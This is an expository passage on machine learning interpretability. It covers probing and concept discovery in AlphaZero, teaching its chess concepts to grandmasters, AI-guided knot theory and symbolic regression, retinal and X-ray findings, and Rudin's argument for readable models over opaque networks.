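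Such experiments are also hard to run, because a very accurate system makes few mistakes for people to catch. If a network is right 99% of the time, a participant who reviews 16 ordinary cases has an 85% chance of seeing no errors. Researchers can add errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but participants who notice that half the advice is wrong may become more watchful than a doctor who encounters one error a week. The World Economic Forum's article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, although the information they needed was available.

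If people can't reach the required ratio, an organisation can change how it uses their judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* raises the option of letting a superhuman system work alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the person's and the AI's judgements separately, so that neither influences the other, and then combining them. This avoids overreliance, but the person's judgement can still add little when the network performs much better than they do.

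## Can people learn from a network what it knows and they do not?

People who can't improve a network's decisions by overriding them may still improve their own by studying the network. AlphaGo's surprising 37th move suggested that people had something to learn from it. To learn it, they have to find the idea behind the move, put that idea into a form they can use and check that it works in new cases.

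### Known concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether this network contains the concepts that human players use. They looked for them with linear probes. A linear probe is a linear model whose inputs are a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given case. The method has five steps:

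1. Choose a concept that a program can calculate for any chess position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops.
2. Run the network on many positions and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the concept from these activations, without changing the network.
4. Measure how well the model predicts the concept in new positions.
5. Repeat this for other layers and for versions of the network saved earlier in training.

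For a concept with numerical values $c$, the third step finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{positions}}\big(w\cdot z + b - c\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $z$ is the list of activations. The last term pushes most weights to zero, as in the lasso.

The team used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit each probe. It took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written scoring formula, and wrote 116 more. After training, probes could predict many of these concepts well.

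A layer of AlphaZero's network can have thousands of activations, so a probe might compute a concept from them even if the network does not. The team also fitted probes to the raw input and to a network with random weights. Those probes were much less accurate for many concepts, so training must have made the information easier to read. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly.

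The probes' mistakes were also informative. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 extreme cases where its prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't have to account for such exchanges because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has therefore learned to look slightly ahead.

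### Present but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The small network described earlier outputs the distance between $a$ and $b$ by adding two middle units, $a-b$ and $b-a$, each set to zero if negative. A probe that subtracts the second unit from the first recovers $a-b$ perfectly, including which number is larger. But the output doesn't depend on which is larger, so swapping the two units' values would change the sign of the probe's reading without changing the output.

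AlphaZero may contain a real example. Stockfish has a concept called imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could detect it in the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not in the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance had a weight of almost zero. A model that used only the difference in piece counts produced piece values close to those that chess teachers give beginners.

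This second regression still shows only a correlation, a limitation the researchers attribute to concept methods in general. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations that carry a concept and recording what happens to the output, as in the swap above.

### Searching for concepts without names

A probe needs a concept that someone can already define, so it can't find an unknown one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started instead from AlphaZero's choices. In each position, AlphaZero's search compares many sequences of moves. The team took the sequence that the search selected and a worse one it had examined, and looked for a pattern in the activations that was stronger along the selected sequence.

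The pattern is a vector $v$, a list with one weight for each activation. The search for it is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall:

$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations after move $t$ of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ holds those after move $t$ of the worse one. A list of zeros would satisfy every condition as written, so in practice the preferred sequence has to score higher by a positive margin.

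Suppose a layer has only three activations and the margin is 1. In one comparison, the preferred sequence raises the second activation by 4 and lowers the third by 2. The smallest vector that meets the margin puts a weight of 0.25 on the second activation and ignores the others. In another comparison, the preferred sequence raises the first activation by 3, lowers the second by 1 and again lowers the third by 2. The first vector fails this comparison, and the smallest one that satisfies both puts a weight of −0.5 on the third activation alone. More comparisons therefore help remove accidental patterns. The team compared each preferred sequence with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

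One layer the researchers searched has 16,384 activations. They chose it partly because its activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. This suggests AlphaZero's games contain something extra, although the number of directions is only a rough guide to the number of concepts. They also limited the search to positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because concepts that appear late in training are more likely to be advanced.

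Most of the resulting vectors were of little use. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to a single position. Two filters removed them:

- Teachability: the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
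- Novelty: the team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares games, so it may also pass concepts that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

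### Four grandmasters

The team then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The team's earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles of some kind, and Kramnik also co-authored the probing study.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or second test. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

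| Player | Before study | After study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

The changes here are calculated from the scores. The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would match a score of 7 out of 16.

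One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The natural move was to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated the bishop to that square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, because the advanced pawn had left Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The player tested on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. A player described an idea from another puzzle of the same concept as useful but "not natural".

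All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85, it should be about 0.3 or more. The gain may well be real, but the study measured it less precisely than the reported error implies. The team calls the result a proof of concept.

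The study also had no control group of players. The team did make a comparison when it taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and lessons on a concept helped much more than lessons on random positions. By the last test, each player had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the answer was a strange-looking move, so the players may have started to look for such moves. The team accepts that this is possible, but argues that players at this level always search for hidden ideas. A few more grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have shown whether this happened.

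The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in games. A plan that wins for AlphaZero may require more precision in later moves than any person can manage.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among work that proposes a precise use for what researchers find inside a model and demonstrates its value. That seems right for teaching other networks, but generous for teaching people.

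### From a prediction to a theorem

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because people can prove what they think they have learned. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string. Some of its properties come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as the volume of that space. Mathematicians had mostly studied the two kinds separately.

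In 2021, Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric properties (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, *Nature*). It was right for about 78% of knots, far too often for luck, so the signature and the geometry had to be related. To find the relation, they calculated how much a small change in each property changed the network's error, averaged over many knots. Three properties stood out, all describing the geometry close to the knot. A new network given only these three was about as accurate as the first, so the other properties added little.

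The mathematicians then studied these numbers themselves. They combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is always roughly twice the signature, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the volume. The conjecture fitted several large sets of knots but was false, and the team constructed counterexamples. Adding another geometric property that had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius, gave a statement they could prove. There is a constant $c$ such that for every knot $K$ with this kind of geometry,

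$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\ \le\ c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^{3}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol the volume and inj the injectivity radius.

The mathematicians used the importance scores only as leads, so wrong scores would only have wasted some of their time. The theorem holds whether or not the network used anything like the natural slope. But people did most of the work, including the definition, the counterexamples and the proof. The network may also have been larger than necessary. In 2024, Ziming Liu and others reported slightly higher accuracy on the same task with a model of about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in the original network.

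### From a network to a formula

In the knot study, people wrote the formula. Symbolic regression automates this step. A program starts with simple formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps those that fit the data best for their length. When the data are a network's outputs, the resulting equation is a surrogate model of the network.

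Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues applied it to a problem in cosmology in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). Dark matter gathers in clumps. The team trained a network on a simulated universe to predict how dense the matter around each clump is. One part of the network calculated a contribution from each neighbouring clump, and the other combined the sum of these contributions with the properties of the clump itself. The team trained the network to describe each neighbour with as few numbers as possible. They then fitted a formula to each part separately, because two short formulas are much easier to find than one long one.

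The resulting equation was new. It adds up the masses of the neighbours, with distant ones counting less, and adjusts the sum for the clump's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula the researchers had designed by hand.

They then repeated the exercise without the densest regions, about a fifth of the data, and tested both models there. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the dense regions, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was therefore more accurate than the network where neither had any data, although a surrogate usually loses some of a network's advantage. Some of what the network had learned was apparently specific to its training data, and the formula was too short to express it.

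The equation doesn't explain why the matter is arranged this way, and its constants come from fitting a simulation rather than from a physical theory, but physicists can test it on other simulations and try to derive it. The approach also depends on a network whose parts each do something simple, and a language model doesn't divide as cleanly into such parts.

### What a network found in the eye

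In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors can't do this, and nobody knew which features of the photograph the network used.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained their own network on the task and studied post-hoc explanations of its predictions, which highlight parts of the photograph. From these they listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They found nine of the differences when they measured all 14 in a separate set of photographs, and five when they measured those nine in a further set. In men's eyes, for instance, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

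Without the repeated testing, anyone relying only on the highlighted pictures would have believed all 14 ideas that the explanations had suggested, but nine of them turned out to be wrong or too weak to confirm.

The team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts, but afterwards they did much better. As in the chess study, no similar group took the test twice without the lesson. Practice is a less likely explanation here, though, because people can't learn which photographs show men's eyes by looking at more of them unless someone supplies the answers.

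The tests confirmed facts about eyes, not about the network, which may also rely on other differences. No one needs a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, but the study is useful because the same steps could work for a disease.

Another case has been harder to explain. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The researchers checked body size, breast density, disease and other possible explanations, and none accounted for it. The networks still succeeded on images so heavily filtered that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays. In 2024, Lotter traced part of the effect in chest X-rays to how staff had taken and processed the images. The effect was therefore at least partly explainable despite the earlier failures, but this work has not explained the rest.

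### Concepts that may not translate

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these xeno-representations. A researcher with complete access to the model could find such a representation, measure it and change it, and still be unable to say what it means.

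They separate this from the weaker claims that a network can outperform people at something they understand, or produce an idea that people would never have had but can follow once they see it. A new combination of familiar ideas doesn't count either, because people can grasp it from its parts, as they can picture a mermaid. By this standard, the knot theorem and the dark matter formula don't count, because both consist of quantities that specialists already understood.

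Part of their case is a counting argument. A network of only ten units, each either on or off, has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible states. Any set of states is a possible distinction, so there are $2^{1024}$ distinctions, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of 30 characters gives only about $10^{148}$ texts of 100 characters, so almost all the distinctions have no description that short. If the number of states is infinite, most distinctions have no finite description.

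This is true, but it applies equally to ten light switches. Nearly all of those distinctions are arbitrary lists that no network would use. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say it is an empirical question whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts.

Their point about the existing evidence is stronger. A probe needs a human label, and even methods that work without labels are usually judged successful when people recognise the results. Researchers who search for familiar concepts will mostly find familiar concepts, so their many successes give little evidence of how much else the networks have learned. The AlphaZero studies have the same bias. McGrath and colleagues also used a program to break the activations into patterns without human labels, and most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts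 that a single vector can represent, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for representations that researchers can find repeatedly, that have consistent effects on the model's behaviour when changed, and for which descriptions keep failing or contradicting one another. The third condition is the weak one, since descriptions can fail because the concept is foreign to people or because nobody has found the right description yet. In 2022, networks' ability to read race from X-rays might have seemed to meet this condition.

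Human concepts also change. Nobody had a word for the natural slope before 2021, and ophthalmologists learned to see differences they had missed for their whole careers. The chess study suggests that people may be able to learn a concept that can't be fully put into words. Schut and colleagues write that they can't label their concepts without oversimplifying them, yet the players seem to have learned some of them from examples, as people learn to recognise a face.

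None of these cases involved a large language model, the kind of system Pierucci and colleagues have in mind. They are also successes that researchers chose to publish, so they can't show what share of a network's knowledge people could learn. Some of the best players in the world made no progress on five of the 13 chess concepts. With four puzzles per test, the cause could be bad luck, too little time or a concept that people can't acquire.

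A representation that nobody can interpret could still be somewhat useful for oversight. A hospital could record when the representation is active in a diagnostic network and what changes when it is suppressed. But doctors could not tell whether it indicated disease or, like the clues in the chest X-rays, where the image came from.

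## Why not use a simple model from the start?

A hospital that can't tell what its network relies on could instead use a model that its staff can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should do this wherever a readable model is as accurate. Rudin reasons that an explanation matching everything a network computes would be an equivalent model, which people could use in place of the network, and that any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If explanations agree with the network 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and users don't know which.

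The first half of the dilemma applies to VIPER's small Pong tree, because the proof held only if people used the tree in place of the network. The second half is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, the earlier test that switched the pension field in a bank's records accurately shows the role of pensions, but little else about the network.

### Three rules against a commercial score

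Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. A program called CORELS produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
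4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Dressel and Farid studied the same county in 2018 and found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a linear model using only age and the number of prior convictions was right about 67%.

CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

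The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules in the list. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on these data. Such searches are also becoming more practical. Vidal and Ferry report that one widely used type of solver is between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

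Short lists need less data entry, which reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. The list is also easy to dispute. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including one who has never committed an offence, and a defence lawyer can point this out without hiring an expert.

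But COMPAS was designed by experts by hand and is not a deep network, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The example shows that a simple model can match an expensive secret one, but it is weaker evidence that a simple model can match a deep network. Still, the accuracy of about two thirds suggests that these records contain little that a more complex model could use.

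### Why many models are almost equally good

Breiman gave this situation a name in 2001, the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here $F$ is the type of model under consideration, $L$ is the error and $f^*$ is the best model of that type.

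Unpredictable outcomes make this set large. Suppose ten groups each contain 2% of defendants, and in each group the chance of another arrest is 52%. The best model predicts an arrest for all ten groups. Predicting no arrest for one group instead lowers accuracy by 2% × (52% − 48%), or 0.08 percentage points. Doing this for all ten lowers it by only 0.8 points, so all $2^{10}$ = 1,024 ways to assign predictions to the groups are within 0.8 points of the best. If the chance of arrest were 98%, predicting no arrest for just one group would lower accuracy by 1.92 points, and only the best model itself would be within 0.8 points.

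Simple models are scattered among all possible models like the points of a grid. A large region of good models probably contains some of these points, while a small region may fall between them. The region tends to be large when much of the outcome is unpredictable from the data, so a simple model is then likely to be good enough. The right label for a clear photograph of a dog is nearly certain, so labeling it is more like the 98% case. Even a large Rashomon set can contain no readable model. For example, ten image networks trained from different starting weights may be equally accurate, but all ten are opaque.

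The 1,024 models give conflicting predictions for a fifth of the defendants, so the choice of model determines which of them are classified as a risk. Choosing a readable model doesn't make that choice less arbitrary, but the defendants can at least see the rule.

### Tables of data

Rudin expects little difference between simple and complex models when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

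For years, the strongest alternatives to simple models on tabular data were boosted trees rather than deep networks. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that tree-based models still outperformed deep networks on typical tabular data. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that the networks had caught up. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and compared 16 types of model. Each model in the table is a weighted average of several tuned versions, except the random forest, which is a single untuned model. An Elo rating reflects how often a model beats the others, and a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

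| Model | Type | Elo | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Deep network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| TabM | Deep network | 1552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model with some interactions | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees that vote | 1000 | 21.0% |

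The readable model in this table is the explainable boosting machine, the same kind of additive model that exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Based on the ratings, RealMLP would beat it on about 83% of datasets, but usually not by much. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error in the last column is 1 minus the AUC. If the readable model had an AUC of 0.85, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.87. Whether this difference matters depends on the decision. The readable model's result also comes from an average of several versions, which is harder to read than a single version.

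Networks have since moved ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network trained only on artificial tables. The network takes a whole table of past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. On the 51 TabArena datasets, it beat tuned boosted trees about 80% of the time. With the newer models included, the best model's error was on average 13.6% lower than LightGBM's, compared with 8.3% a year earlier. The explainable boosting machine is not in the 2026 comparison, but the best model's lead over it has presumably grown too.

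Prior Labs tested its own model, and one of TabArena's creators is affiliated with the company, but other benchmarks give similar results. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest networks of this type won about 83% of the time on 189 classification tasks. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, already lists successors such as TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2.

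These averages combine datasets with very different results. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUCs for individual tables. On one about breast cancer, an earlier version of TabPFN scored 0.885 and logistic regression 0.852, while the boosted-tree models CatBoost and XGBoost scored only 0.830 and 0.773. On another medical table, logistic regression scored a perfect 1.000 and TabPFN 0.952. An organisation therefore has to measure the gap on its own data.

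Boosted trees are classical models, but nobody can read hundreds of them as a whole. TabPFN-3's software can convert the network into a set of trees for a particular dataset. Prior Labs suggests this for organisations whose regulators require familiar types of model. The trees would meet that requirement, but people still couldn't read them as a whole.

Small trees can mislead as well. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient is over 70, then checks her kidney function on both branches, and always forecasts nine days if it is poor. An 80-year-old with poor kidney function would read that her age and her kidneys explain the forecast, although her age made no difference. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations read directly off interpretable models can contain any number of such unnecessary features. But it adds that for trees and rule lists, unlike for deep networks, a program can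 quickly find exact explanations that leave these features out.

### Images and language

A single pixel means little, so a short rule list on pixels won't recognise a bird. Researchers have instead made parts of image networks readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues use one network to score concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour or bone spurs in a knee, and a second model to make the prediction from these scores alone. If the second model is linear, a person can read how much weight it gives each concept. A radiologist who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score, and the second model updates its prediction.

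The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model mislabelled about 20% and an ordinary network about 17.5%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Another design compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, so a person can see which example a bird's head resembled. Its developers, including Rudin, reported that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

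In a concept bottleneck, the part that finds the concepts is still an opaque network. People also have to label the concepts in the training images, so the model can use only distinctions they already know. This could remove what lets a network outperform people. In 2018, nobody could have supplied the concepts for telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added a layer of named concepts to language models, which remained competitive with ordinary models at text classification. But sorting reviews into positive and negative is much easier than answering any question a user might ask. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but write that no interpretable design is known for many modern models, including large language models. They say post-hoc methods are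 often the only tools available for these models.

### Where simple models fall furthest behind

Networks outperform people most clearly in Go and on hard science questions, and no rule list or additive model performs nearly as well on either. Rudin's argument for simple models is therefore least helpful where people find it hardest to check a network's answers. In 2018, after years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. Many of those problems involved records with meaningful features, and far fewer people then asked chat assistants medical questions.

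*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that simple models can't adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. But a test score doesn't establish which model leads to the best outcomes.

*Stop comparing spells* considers a hypothetical choice between two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of measurements and catches 85%. The article first responds that such gaps often arise because too little effort went into the readable model. The pneumonia data support this. Logistic regression had been much less accurate than the neural networks of the 1990s, but the later additive model was at least as accurate as the random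 forests and boosted trees that Caruana and colleagues compared it with. However, effort has not produced a readable chat assistant, and there is no sign that more effort will soon produce one.

### Passing hard cases to a network

An organisation can also combine the two, as in the hybrid models described earlier. Suppose a readable model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and a network in 950:

| | 700 easy cases | 300 hard cases | All 1,000 |
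|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 686 right | 164 right | 850 |
| Network | 690 right | 260 right | 950 |
| Readable model for easy cases, network for hard ones | 686 right | 260 right | 946 |

The combination gives only four fewer correct answers than the network alone, and people can follow the whole calculation in 70% of cases. But 96 of the network's 100 extra correct answers are in the hard cases, where people still can't follow how it reaches its decisions. Reviewers can spend their time on those 300 cases, but each one is as difficult to review as before. The combination also depends on sorting the cases correctly. If a rare disease looks like a common one, the readable model may classify the case as easy and get it wrong.

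Rudin suggests that an opaque model can also show what accuracy is possible before analysts build a readable one. If the network scores 90% and the first rule list 80%, the analysts know they may have missed a pattern. The dark matter formula came from a similar process.

### How to choose

The first step is to compare the accuracy of the network with that of a carefully built readable model, on the cases where the organisation will use them. In the cardiac arrest example, the two models must also be compared at the same number of false alarms, since any model can catch more cases by raising more alarms.

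The next step is to work out what the extra errors cost. If 100 patients a year have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model warns doctors of ten more. Against this, the hospital has to set the risk that the model has a serious fault that its approximate explanations don't reveal. Suppose such a fault would make it catch only 45 cases, 30 fewer than the readable model. If $p$ is the probability of such a fault, $g$ the gain without it and $l$ the loss with it, the opaque model is the better choice when

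$$(1-p)\,g>p\,l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{g}{g+l}$$

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, $p$ has to be below 25%. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, but a trial in the hospital's own wards could lower it far more reliably than a heatmap could.

When people are owed reasons for a decision, a wrong explanation is itself a harm. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications, and a network decides 100 more of them correctly than an additive model would. The lender refuses 4,000 applicants and explains the refusals with a surrogate that matches the network's decision in 95% of those cases. The other 200 applicants receive reasons under which they should have got the loan. To prefer the network, the lender would have to value 100 better decisions above 200 false explanations, and American credit law may not allow that, because it requires accurate reasons.

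Rudin proposes that no one be allowed to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it doesn't decide in advance how much accuracy is worth giving up, and it would make organisations measure the difference in accuracy.

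There is no readable model to compare with a chat assistant that answers medical questions. The alternatives are a doctor working without the assistant or, for many patients, no advice at all, so the comparison has to include the errors and delays that come with both.
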